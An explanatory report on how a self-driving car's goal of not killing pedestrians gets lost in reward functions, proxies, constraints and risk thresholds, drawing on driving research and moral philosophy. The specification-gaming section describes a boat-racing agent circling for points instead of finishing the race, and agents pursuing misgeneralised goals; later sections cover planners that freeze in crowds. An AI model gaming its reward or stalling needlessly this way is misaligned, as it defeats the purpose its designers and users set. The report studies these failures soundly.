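# How an AI agent can fail a simple goal: the self-driving car told not to kill pedestrians

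## What does it mean to give a machine a goal?

To give a machine a goal, people have to express what they want in a form that software can act on: a formula, a rule, a set of examples or a written instruction. The machine can then do something different from what they wanted, even when the goal was simple and everyone involved understood it. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers call these mismatches specification problems. A self-driving car told "do not kill pedestrians" is a convenient example for tracing such a problem from beginning to end.

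The instruction "don't kill pedestrians" looks easy because people agree on it. Even drivers who disagree about speed limits and cycle lanes accept it, and nobody needs a legal definition to recognise a plain violation. "Drive considerately" would be much harder to agree on. But the agreement exists between people. The car's computer takes in numbers from sensors and sends out numbers to the steering, motor and brakes, and engineers have to build everything in between.

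Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, has logged more than 220 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), its cars were in 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. So a machine can usually carry out something close to the instruction not to kill pedestrians. It can also fail badly. In 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman 5.6 seconds after its sensors first detected her.

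### Agents, policies and rewards

An *agent* is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. In a self-driving car, the agent is the software that sets the steering and braking. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning treats everything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors. By that rule, the car's cameras and brakes are part of the environment, along with the road and the people on it.

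The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. For example, a car's policy might include braking hard if a person is twenty metres ahead and walking towards the lane. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, defines a policy as a mapping from *perceived* states to actions. The policy therefore responds to what the sensors and software have registered, which may differ from what is on the road.

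Engineers can write a policy by hand or train it. In *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error, the agent receives a number called the reward after each action, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as high as possible. The *reward function* is the formula that calculates each reward.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a paper on training driving software from recorded data, contains a working example of a goal, a formula that scores 3.2 seconds of driving at a time. If the car collides with anything or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, the score is −5. Otherwise the car earns points for progress along its route, with fewer points for poor lane-keeping, unsuitable speed, a rough ride or a thin margin to other objects. The formula has no separate term for pedestrians, so hitting a person scores −5, the same as hitting a parked van or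 cutting across a verge.

A *constraint* is a limit the agent must respect while it pursues another objective. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated safety tests, explains how constraints differ from ordinary rewards using a car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. With an ordinary reward function, the designers fix the fine before training starts, and reckless driving can still earn more than careful driving if trips pay well enough. With a constraint, the designers instead fix an acceptable collision rate, and the training process raises the fine until the agent meets that rate. "Do not kill pedestrians" sounds much more like a constraint than a reward, but under this scheme somebody still has to specify an acceptable rate.

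Researchers disagree about whether every goal can be expressed as a reward. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out the conditions a goal has to meet for that to be true. *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, by Skalse and Abate, proves that standard reward functions cannot express certain classes of task, including those with several separate objectives and those where the agent should be averse to risk. Driving people to work without killing anyone may belong to both classes, but in practice engineers still use a single number as the reward.

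### Specifications and proxies

The *specification* is the form in which designers give the machine its goal. It may be a reward function, a constraint, a set of recordings of human driving or a sentence in English. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term more broadly, to include the choice of training environment. In this sense, if the simulated streets contain no jaywalkers, that omission is part of the specification, whether or not the designers noticed it.

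Nearly every specification rests on a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what people want. Software cannot measure a death that has not happened, so engineers measure things that tend to come before one. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of training methods, lists the usual ingredients: collisions, leaving the road, progress, smoothness, and *time to collision*, which is the number of seconds before the car would hit something if both kept their present course and speed. One widely known driving score, which *DriveReward* (2026) uses as a training reward, combines them like this:

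$$PDMS = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5 \times EP + 5 \times TTC + 2 \times C}{12}$$

Here NC stands for "no at-fault collision", DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. NC multiplies everything after it, so an NC of zero makes the whole score zero, which is about as close as this type of formula comes to a prohibition. But the formula replaces the deaths in the original sentence with collisions, and then counts only at-fault ones. If a pedestrian dies in a crash that the scoring software attributes to the pedestrian, NC does not change.

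### From sensor to steering

Waymo (2020) breaks driving down into four questions: Where am I? What's around me? What will happen next? What should I do? These questions lead to four steps for dealing with a person in the road, such as a man who steps out between two parked vans forty metres ahead.

1. **Detect.** Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that times the reflections of laser pulses) return measurements. Software groups some of them into an object with a position, a size and a speed.
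2. **Classify.** The software attaches a label to the object: pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle, or something else.
3. **Predict.** It computes several paths the object might take over the next few seconds. The label matters at this point, because, as Waymo explains, cars, cyclists and pedestrians move differently.
4. **Plan.** It generates possible trajectories for the car, each with its own path and speed, and selects one. Steering and braking commands follow, and the cycle starts again.

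"Do not kill pedestrians" can be written into the planning step, most obviously as a penalty or a constraint on trajectories that come too near the man, but the earlier steps determine what that rule applies to. If it covers objects labelled "pedestrian", it protects the man only once the software has given him that label. If the prediction step assigns almost no probability to people crossing between parked vans, the planner will compute a low risk for a trajectory that runs straight into him. An engineer who chooses the labels, or the examples the prediction software learns from, is therefore writing part of the goal, probably without thinking of it that way.

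A goal can also sit outside the chain. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Much of the goal is also set in training, before the car goes out on the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains its driving software in simulation with rewards and penalties, and how a second AI model, the Critic, flags poor driving for correction. The standard the Critic applies is therefore another version of the goal.

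One piece of software may handle several of the four steps. Waymo once had a dedicated model for detecting pedestrians and has since merged such models into a few large ones. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), with "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo says such networks need additional guardrails to meet its safety standard. Axios points out that this position also favours the company with the longest head start, and that the argument is still open. A pure end-to-end network may have no line of code where an engineer could add a rule about pedestrians, so the goal has to be taught through the training examples and the training reward.

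### Three versions of one goal

A goal can be written down in many places, so it helps to distinguish what people meant, what they wrote and what the machine ends up doing. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, draws this distinction using a robot that has to move a mug. It calls the three the ideal, design and revealed specifications. From here on, this report uses the plainer names in the left-hand column below.

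| Version of the goal | Rudner and Toner's term | The mug | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Ideal specification | Move the mug in good time and break nothing | Take people where they are going and kill nobody on foot |
| Specified | Design specification | Keep a set distance from objects; lose points for slowness or a wrong position | Lose 5 points for any collision; gain points for progress |
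| Served by the agent's behaviour | Revealed specification | Whatever the robot in fact does with the mug | For instance: brake for people at marked crossings |

Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and they assumed that a high score would reflect good racing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them again and again. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored on average 20% more than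 human players. Sutton and Barto warn in their textbook of a similar problem in chess, where a program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and still lose the game.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent's behaviour serves a different goal from the one specified, even if the specification is correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a system that receives the right feedback throughout its training and still behaves, in new situations, as though it were pursuing something else. If a car trains only on streets where every pedestrian uses a marked crossing, "brake for people" and "brake for people at crossings" produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so the car could learn either rule. On a road without crossings, a car that had learned the second rule would not brake for a pedestrian. Researchers have produced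 the effect in simpler settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a game-playing agent that headed for the place where a coin had always been, even after researchers had moved the coin.

In Shah and colleagues' definition, a policy has a goal if its behaviour fits that goal. It does not need an inner wish or even an internal representation of the goal. The definition also requires that the agent still be capable of doing what people intended. A car that veers off the road because mud covers its cameras has lost an ability, and its failure can be explained without mentioning goals. A car that drives skilfully and brakes smoothly at every crossing, but runs into a man between two vans, is a better candidate for having the wrong goal.

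Designers can use the score to help tell the failures apart. The boat collected more points than people did, so anyone watching only the points would have thought it had succeeded. An agent with a misgeneralised goal typically scores badly too once its surroundings change, so a designer who keeps measuring can notice. The same car can have both a flawed reward function and a policy that has learned a goal different from the one the function rewards.

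### How this differs from the trolley problem

Public discussion of the ethics of self-driving cars has mostly been about whom a car should harm when it can't avoid harming someone. This is a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the driving version, a group of pedestrians runs in front of a car that can avoid them only by hitting someone on the pavement. People disagree about what the car should do. The goal "do not kill pedestrians" raises a different question, which is whether the machine will do what everyone wants when, as is usually the case, the harm is avoidable.

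Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects that the bystander in the trolley problem makes one choice with certain results, while a car makes a long sequence of choices under uncertainty. She would rather people question engineers about the objectives they select. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, find the point about uncertainty weak, since a philosopher can easily write a case in which the switch works only 80% of the time. Their own objection is based on how engineers train these systems. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible but disagree about how much of the training data should consist of unavoidable crashes. One fears that training on rare dilemmas would make the car worse at ordinary driving and so cause more crashes. If that programmer is right, the car that saves the most lives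 overall might steer into the larger group in some very rare dilemma, and both programmers would have reason to accept that.

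## What does "do not kill pedestrians" leave unsaid?

"Do not kill pedestrians" names one outcome to avoid, but it does not mention reaching a destination or how large a chance of a death is acceptable. Several of its words also have more than one reasonable meaning. Human drivers fill these gaps without noticing, but engineers have to fill them deliberately. If they don't, the software will still end up with some answer.

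### The parked car

A car that never leaves its garage will not run anyone over, so it obeys the instruction more reliably than any car on the road. Computer scientists distinguish a *safety property*, which requires that something bad never happens, from a *liveness property*, which requires that something good eventually happens. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) illustrates both with traffic lights. Showing green to north–south and east–west traffic at the same time violates a safety property, while a light that stays red forever violates a liveness property, although a waiting driver can't tell at first whether the light is broken or just slow.

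Leslie Lamport drew the distinction in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made it exact. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. A property P is a safety property if every run σ that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which nothing can put it right:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

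Here σᵢ is the first i states of the run and β is any continuation. "Do not kill pedestrians" fits, because no amount of good driving afterwards undoes a death. Liveness works the other way round. However a run has begun (call the beginning α), some continuation must still satisfy the property:

$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

"The passenger eventually arrives" is a liveness property. A car that has sat in a garage for a year has not yet violated it, because the car could still set off tomorrow.

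Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A self-driving car's goal divides easily into a liveness half, "take people where they are going", and a safety half, "kill nobody on foot". "Do not kill pedestrians" states only the safety half. According to the newsletter Computer Things, a system that just sits there satisfies every safety property.

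A parked car can violate a safety property. "Arrive within forty minutes" is one by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because it fails at an identifiable moment. Passengers usually want a deadline like this, not just a promise that they will arrive eventually. But "do not kill pedestrians" doesn't contain a deadline, so somebody has to supply one.

### The freezing robot

A robot that sets off and then gets stuck is a more realistic worry than a car that stays in the garage, which no company would sell. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the planning software rates every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive moves, even though a usable path typically exists.

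If the software predicts each person's movements separately, its uncertainty grows with every second it looks ahead, until the places where somebody might be cover the whole floor. But *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that even perfect prediction would not solve the problem. A robot that knew exactly where everyone was going to walk would still have to fit its path into the space left over. As more people enter a fixed area, the best remaining path gets worse without limit. Even in a sparse crowd, a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot into a long detour.

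People get through crowds by making room for one another. Trautman's software therefore predicted the robot's path and the pedestrians' paths jointly, allowing for people to shift a little as the robot approached. He rejected the simpler assumption that everyone would give way, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He tested his planners in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. At close to one person per square metre, his best cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

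Planners trained by reinforcement learning still often freeze in crowds, according to the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026). *MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (Mundane, 2026) measured freezing in a simulated corridor, where a robot had 20 seconds to reach a goal 14 metres away. It compared a cautious planner, which predicted where people would walk and attached a very large penalty to entering the space ahead of them, with one that treated people as if they were standing still. Each planner had 100 trials at each level of crowding.

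| Pedestrians in the corridor | Cautious planner: collided | Cautious planner: ran out of time | Comparison planner: collided | Comparison planner: ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 7% | 22% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 22% | 71% | 0% |
| 7 | 0% | 59% | 82% | 0% |

The cautious planner was clearly better. Even in the densest crowd, it arrived safely in 41% of trials, compared with 18% for the other planner. But someone who checked only for collisions would give it a perfect score in every row, including the densest crowd, where it usually failed to arrive.

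Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, warn that large collision penalties can encourage freezing. They trained a robot with an additional penalty for coming too close to someone, which weakens as the crowd gets denser. The robot stood still less than 1% of the time. With 21 pedestrians in a three-metre square, it reached its goal without touching anyone in 86% of episodes, and in most of the others it got there after at least one collision. Those collisions might be tolerable for a small, slow robot in a corridor, but not for a car.

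### The risk is never zero

Suppose the designers put the trip back into the goal but give the prohibition absolute priority. The car must first minimize the risk to pedestrians, and may consider the trip only when choosing between equally safe options. Philosophers call this *lexical priority*, after the way a dictionary orders words, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

Driving always carries some risk. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, after a delay of 0.2 seconds, needs about 15 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 6 metres from 30 km/h. If a child runs out closer than that, the car can't stop in time, however good its software is. The World Economic Forum's *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, an essay by a philosopher working with engineers at Stanford, points out that any car moving faster than walking pace has this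 problem, and that walking pace is far too slow to be useful.

Suppose a trip has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing a pedestrian. Under lexical priority, the software compares that risk with the risk of staying parked, assuming for simplicity that the latter is zero. The car stays parked because that risk is lower. It stays parked even if the passenger needs to get to hospital, since the value of the trip would count only if the risks were equal. Making the car a thousand times safer would not change the result, because the risk of driving would still be above zero.

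The instruction could forbid any action that has some chance of killing a pedestrian. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, calls this policy zero risk tolerance. He objects that it would forbid almost everything, because nearly every act has some chance of breaking nearly any rule. Even a parked car might roll down a hill and hit someone. The opposite policy forbids an action only when it is certain to kill someone. Since nothing on the road is certain in advance, the prohibition would never apply, and a valuable enough trip could justify a 99% chance of killing someone.

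That leaves a threshold. Say the car may make any trip with a risk below 1 in 10 million. A trip with a risk of 1 in 100 million passes easily. But if a fleet makes 100 million such trips, and the risks are independent, then

$$\text{expected deaths} = 10^{8} \times 10^{-8} = 1$$

$$P(\text{at least one death}) = 1 - (1 - 10^{-8})^{10^{8}} \approx 0.63$$

Every trip satisfies the rule, but we should still expect the fleet to kill someone. The combined risk passes the threshold much earlier, on the eleventh trip, which a car making two trips each working day reaches on the second Monday morning.

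An individual driver may never think about such totals, but a manufacturer can hardly avoid it because one setting governs every car it sells. The World Economic Forum essay describes this as algorithms becoming policy.

### Can an absolute prohibition survive uncertainty?

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used this difficulty to argue against moral theories that prohibit certain acts no matter how much good the acts would do. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. The rescuers aren't certain whether the skier is doing it on purpose. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, they need to know how confident they must be that the skier is guilty before they may shoot. Setting a threshold, which seems the natural answer, can permit each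 of two such shootings while forbidding the pair, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person is higher for two shootings than for one.

Fake Nous' *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* gives an example in which courts may punish anyone whose chance of being innocent is below 5%. Two defendants each have a 4% chance of being innocent, so convicting either one is allowed. But if both are convicted, the chance of punishing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, which is over the limit. It seems wrong that whether the convictions are allowed should depend on whether they count as two acts or one.

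Defenders of absolute prohibitions have several replies, and they lead to quite different instructions for a car:

- **Do not add up risks to different people.** Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, argue that prohibitions protect individual persons, not sums of people. On this view, what matters is whether a car exposes any particular pedestrian to too much risk. A hundred million trips may spread one expected death so thinly that no single person has a complaint. The reply removes the paradox, but a manufacturer that adopted it could foresee a death and still say that it had wronged nobody in advance.
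- **Ignore very small chances.** Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses proposals to treat sufficiently improbable outcomes as if they could not happen. This frees the car from the garage. A fleet operator who rounded each trip's risk down to zero, however, would predict no deaths from 100 million trips, which is plainly wrong.
- **Prohibit only intended killing.** Huemer considers this route, which relies on the distinction between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. Following Smith and Jackson, he doubts that people can be certain of their own intentions. For a car the reply has a more basic defect. Hardly anyone who builds or uses one intends to kill pedestrians, so the rule would permit nearly any amount of careless driving.
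- **Give the threshold a better foundation.** Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to show where a threshold could come from, using a man who has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house.

In Tarsney's example, helping is infinitely good if there was a promise and worth 5 if there was not. Going to the game is infinitely bad if there was a promise and worth 20 if there was not. Let p be the probability of a promise. Helping has probability p of being worth at least 20, and the game has probability 1 − p. For every other level of value, helping is at least as likely as the game to reach it. So once p reaches one half, helping is at least as likely as the game to reach any level of value, and more likely to reach some. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and it is hard to see why anyone would choose the dominated option. The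 argument gives a principled reason to have a threshold, but one half is far too high a limit for driving, since it would allow a trip with a 40% chance of killing someone.

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach, who lists driving among his examples of risky everyday acts, proves a more general result. If a theory judges each act by its own risk alone, and permits some risks but forbids others, its verdict on the same risks will sometimes depend on whether they are described one at a time or all together. He argues that other kinds of absolutism avoid this problem, including some that compare an act with its alternatives. That may be enough to save the moral theories, but it does not obviously help the car, because one of its alternatives is always to stay parked.

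An engineer can avoid the dispute by giving a death a very large but finite penalty and weighing it against the benefits of the trip. A reward function does this, but a badly chosen penalty can make a crash score better than staying parked.

### Which deaths count?

Even with an agreed level of risk, the words "do not kill pedestrians" allow several readings, and each would produce a different car.

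"Do not kill pedestrians" leaves unclear whether the car must prevent deaths or only avoid causing them. If the goal is to minimise pedestrian deaths, the car should mount the pavement and kill one person there to avoid hitting five in the road. If the goal is only to avoid causing deaths, the car could steer round an injured man lying in its lane and carry on without stopping or calling for help. Most people would want neither. Tarsney distinguishes the two kinds of goal by asking whether the agent should commit one forbidden act now to prevent several later ones. If it should, the goal is to minimise a total; otherwise, the goal is a constraint on what the agent itself does.

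The test also separates "this car must not kill" from "cars must not kill". With the broader goal, a self-driving car might ram a drunk driver's car before it reached a crossing, or block a busy street all afternoon because the human drivers behind it are more dangerous than it is. The narrower goal can also lead to bad results. Suppose a self-driving car stops to let a woman cross a road with two lanes in each direction. The stopped car hides her from a driver coming up in the next lane, who hits her. The self-driving car has still met the narrower goal, because it killed nobody itself.

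Tarsney's test also mentions *later* acts, and "do not kill pedestrians" doesn't settle how much the future should count. A car that weighed future deaths equally with present ones might not brake for a man in the road, because a recording of the crash would help the fleet avoid several others. A car that considered only the present would drive past a row of parked vans at 50 km/h, since nobody is in its way yet. When someone steps out, every action still open to the car may kill him. Many systems look only a limited time ahead. The driving formula in *Beyond Policy Support* covers 3.2 seconds at a time, so a collision four seconds ahead has no effect on the current score.

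"Kill" also leaves out injuries. Taken literally, the instruction would let a car brake just hard enough to make the impact survivable, so that its passenger isn't jolted. But a car that treated all injuries as equal to deaths might swerve to avoid someone's foot and take a one-in-ten chance of killing somebody else. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen argues that minor harms should not outweigh a serious one just because there are many of them. For example, a driver who must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or start a rockslide that destroys a thousand empty parked cars should start the rockslide.

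The instruction also doesn't define "pedestrian", which presumably covers a cyclist who has got off to push, a wheelchair user, a road worker and a person lying in the road after a fall. Software might classify the person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, predict a riding speed, and expect the lane to be clear in a second or two. It might mistake the person on the ground for debris and drive over them. Copying human drivers would not necessarily fix the problem, because they don't treat all pedestrians alike. The World Economic Forum essay cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and black pedestrians waited a third longer.

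### Who should bear the risk?

The instruction doesn't mention passengers. Read literally, it would require a car to drive its owner into a wall to avoid a slight risk to someone on the pavement. Few people would want that, but philosophers disagree about how a car should divide a risk it can't remove.

Kauppinen argues that who should bear the risk depends on who is responsible for it. In his central example, three students race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can't stop, and can miss them only by steering at Sven, who is walking along the footpath. Kauppinen thinks she should not, even though three people may die instead of one, because the students created the danger and Sven did nothing. He thinks it is fairer for the harm from a risky choice to fall on those who made it, though he does not think the students *deserve* to be hit.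 By the same reasoning, he argues that a self-driving car should by default put the higher chance of harm on its user, who chose to travel in a dangerous machine, rather than on an innocent outsider.

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, would also protect Sven, but because of where he is. Lawlor argues that pavements, crossings and traffic islands should be safe spaces, and that a car should not swerve if that would put other people at risk. He doubts that a car could judge responsibility, because it would have to tell adults from children, and people who ran into the road from people who were pushed.

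The two views differ when nobody is to blame. In one of Lawlor's cases, a freak gust blows two pedestrians off the pavement and into the path of a car, while a third stays on. Lawlor holds that there is a strong presumption against driving onto the pavement, even to save the two. Kauppinen holds that when all the potential victims are innocent, a driver who must hit either one or three should steer towards the one. That reasoning seems to favour swerving in Lawlor's case too.

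Lawlor's rule is much easier to put into software, since a car can usually detect the kerb. Kauppinen accepts that machines are worse than people at judging responsibility, and therefore favours restricting self-driving cars in places where they mix a lot with people. But this limitation does little to weaken his claim about passengers, because a car can detect who is inside it without judging anyone's conduct.

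A self-driving car divides risk between the people inside and the people outside whenever it chooses a speed, even though it rarely has to choose between two victims. If it passes a school at 50 km/h instead of 30, the passenger saves a few seconds and the children bear most of the added danger.

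## What happens when the goal is turned into a number?

A reward function reduces everything that happens on a drive to a single total, so it has to score a collision in the same units as progress, time and comfort. If each minute saved adds 6 points and a crash subtracts 600, a crash cancels out a hundred saved minutes. Whoever picks those two numbers decides how much saved time offsets a crash, even if they never work it out.

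In 2017, the developers of CARLA, a driving simulator that many researchers use, trained a car with a five-term formula. The car earns 1 point for each metre of progress along its route and 0.05 points for each km/h it gains in speed. It loses 2 points if it ends up wholly on the pavement, 2 if wholly in the other lane, and 0.00002 if a collision does the maximum damage. A car that drives 500 metres, reaches 60 km/h and then crashes into the other lane therefore scores 501, compared with 0 for a car that never sets off.

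Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out those scores in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, as part of a review of how researchers reward simulated cars. They gathered 19 papers, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied 10 in depth, writing to the researchers for missing details. They also devised eight sanity checks for reward functions. A function that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

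| Check | What to look for | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Points for habits instead of outcomes | 13 of 19 papers |
| 2. Preference orderings | Two drives that people and the formula rank differently | 7 of 9 formulas ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Indifference points | How much crash risk the formula accepts | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
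| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the score | A racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that have no term | Without a term for comfort, jerky driving costs nothing |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | A collision penalty and a repair bill both count damage to the car |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until the trained agent behaves well | All 8 teams that described their process |
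| 8. Incomplete description | Missing details, such as when a run ends | 9 of 10 papers |

### A crash that scores better than parking

The second check compares two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues used a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten formulas, since a collision appeared impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but the other six were for ordinary driving.

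Several of these formulas reward the car continuously for moving but penalize it only once for crashing. In a 2019 paper on driving through a roundabout, the car gained about 5 points every tenth of a second at its best-scoring speed and lost 10 for a collision. At that speed, it could regain the points lost in a crash in about 0.2 seconds. With a penalty ten times larger, it would have needed about 2 seconds.

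A formula can also penalize waiting too heavily. One from 2020 deducted points for every second a car spent below its target speed. A car that sat still until its time ran out scored about −3,711, while one that crashed halfway scored 175.

### How much risk does a formula accept?

Two formulas passed the parking test, but that only shows that they rate staying parked above a *certain* crash. Real trips carry a chance of one. The *indifference point* is the crash risk at which a reward function rates driving and staying parked as equally good. If p is the probability of completing the trip and G is the total score, then at that point

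$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points and staying parked earns nothing. A crash halfway earns 50 points for progress and then loses 1,000, for a total of −950. This gives

$$0 = 100p - 950(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{950}{1050} \approx 0.905$$

Under the formula, driving therefore scores higher than parking as long as the car completes more than about 90.5% of its trips. At that rate, the car completes 9.5 trips for every crash. Including the half trip that ends in the crash, it travels ten trip lengths, or 100 km, per crash. Even with a penalty ten times the value of a trip, a car that crashes every 101 km scores higher than a parked one.

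When parking scores zero, there is a shortcut. The car breaks even when the points it has earned on the road equal the penalty, so the distance between crashes at the indifference point is the penalty divided by the points per kilometre. Here that is 1,000 ÷ 10, or 100 km. To require at least a million kilometres between crashes, the designers would need a penalty of

$$10 \text{ points per km} \times 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ km} = 10{,}000{,}000 \text{ points}$$

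That is 100,000 times the reward for completing a trip. Few people would arrive at such a number by choosing one that felt large.

Knox and colleagues applied the test to the two formulas that had passed. One, from 2018, was for crossing road junctions, and its indifference point was one collision per 0.11 km. The other came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, and subtracted 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for hitting a pedestrian or an obstacle at v metres per second. It was the strictest of the nine, but a car that crashed every 1.1 km still scored higher by driving than by staying parked.

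For comparison, the paper multiplied the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, an estimate of how much being over the drink-drive limit raises the risk, and got roughly one crash per 2,000 km. This figure is crude, and it leaves out many minor bumps because it uses only police-reported crashes. But LeTS-Drive's formula would have had to be about 2,000 times stricter to match it, so a more careful estimate probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

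### Why not make the penalty enormous?

A car that is learning to drive crashes constantly at first. Suppose it drives one kilometre between crashes, earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 10 million points per crash. It scores best by staying still, but then it gets no more practice and never becomes good enough to score more by driving. Some researchers therefore defend small penalties as necessary for a car to learn at all. The robots that froze in crowds show that it is reasonable to worry that a large penalty will stop a car from moving.

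Knox and colleagues reply that designers should deal with a learner's early clumsiness by changing how it trains, not by changing the goal. They could start with a policy that already drives fairly well. Or they could write down the real penalty, begin training with a much smaller one, and raise it as the car improves. In the example above, driving still gains more points than it loses as long as the penalty is less than 10 points for each kilometre between crashes. So the penalty would start below 10, could approach 10,000 once the car was driving 1,000 km between crashes, and would finish at 10 million.

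The final penalty matters because it represents what the designers want. If they stop at whatever penalty got the car moving, they let a training aid permanently define acceptable driving. The reply is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it on a driving task. It leaves later work to show that a car can learn from a reward function that passes the checks.

### Where do the numbers come from?

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This probably catches the most blatant faults, but it fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one set of roads and one length of training. Designers may then train the final version for much longer than any they watched.

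Some trial and error is harmless. If the designers watch the car and realise they forgot about passengers' comfort, they should add a term for it. But if they change the penalty for a crash because the agent learns better that way, the penalty no longer reflects how bad a crash is.

Choosing the terms can be as hard as choosing the weights. The fraction of the route completed is an obvious measure of progress, but it can give the same score to a useful service and a useless one. A taxi service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway averages 50% progress, and so does one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second, as would most passengers.

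They suggest measuring everything in money, so that the terms don't need arbitrary weights. Governments already do this for deaths. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used a "value of statistical life" of 11.6 million dollars, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose a 10 km trip is worth 20 dollars more than it costs to run, ignoring every harm except deaths. The trips would then break even at one death per 580,000 trips, or 5.8 million km. At that rate, Waymo's 220 million miles of driving would have included about 60 deaths.

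Such a formula would still reward any safety improvement that cost less than the value assigned to the deaths it prevented, so that death rate wouldn't be its target. But a fleet with that record would still score as just worth running, which many people would dispute. Putting a monetary value on a death makes the tradeoff explicit but doesn't settle what that value should be.

### Points for good habits

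*Reward shaping* means adding rewards that guide a learner towards useful behaviour. It's tempting because a car that earns points only on arrival might wander for a very long time without arriving. Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 papers used rewards for habits that usually go with good driving, including staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight and overtaking.

These habits are sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably at the roadside. A penalty for steering slightly lowers the reward for swerving. The standard textbook advice is to reward the outcome people want and let the agent work out how to achieve it.

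Real outcomes can conflict too. A term for fuel costs, for example, also discourages a car from accelerating out of danger. But fuel costs matter in themselves, so if the designers have weighted them correctly, using more fuel to avoid a crash, or accepting a tiny enough risk to save fuel, is the trade they want. Being in the centre of the lane doesn't matter in itself, so a car that gives up safety to stay there gains only a higher score.

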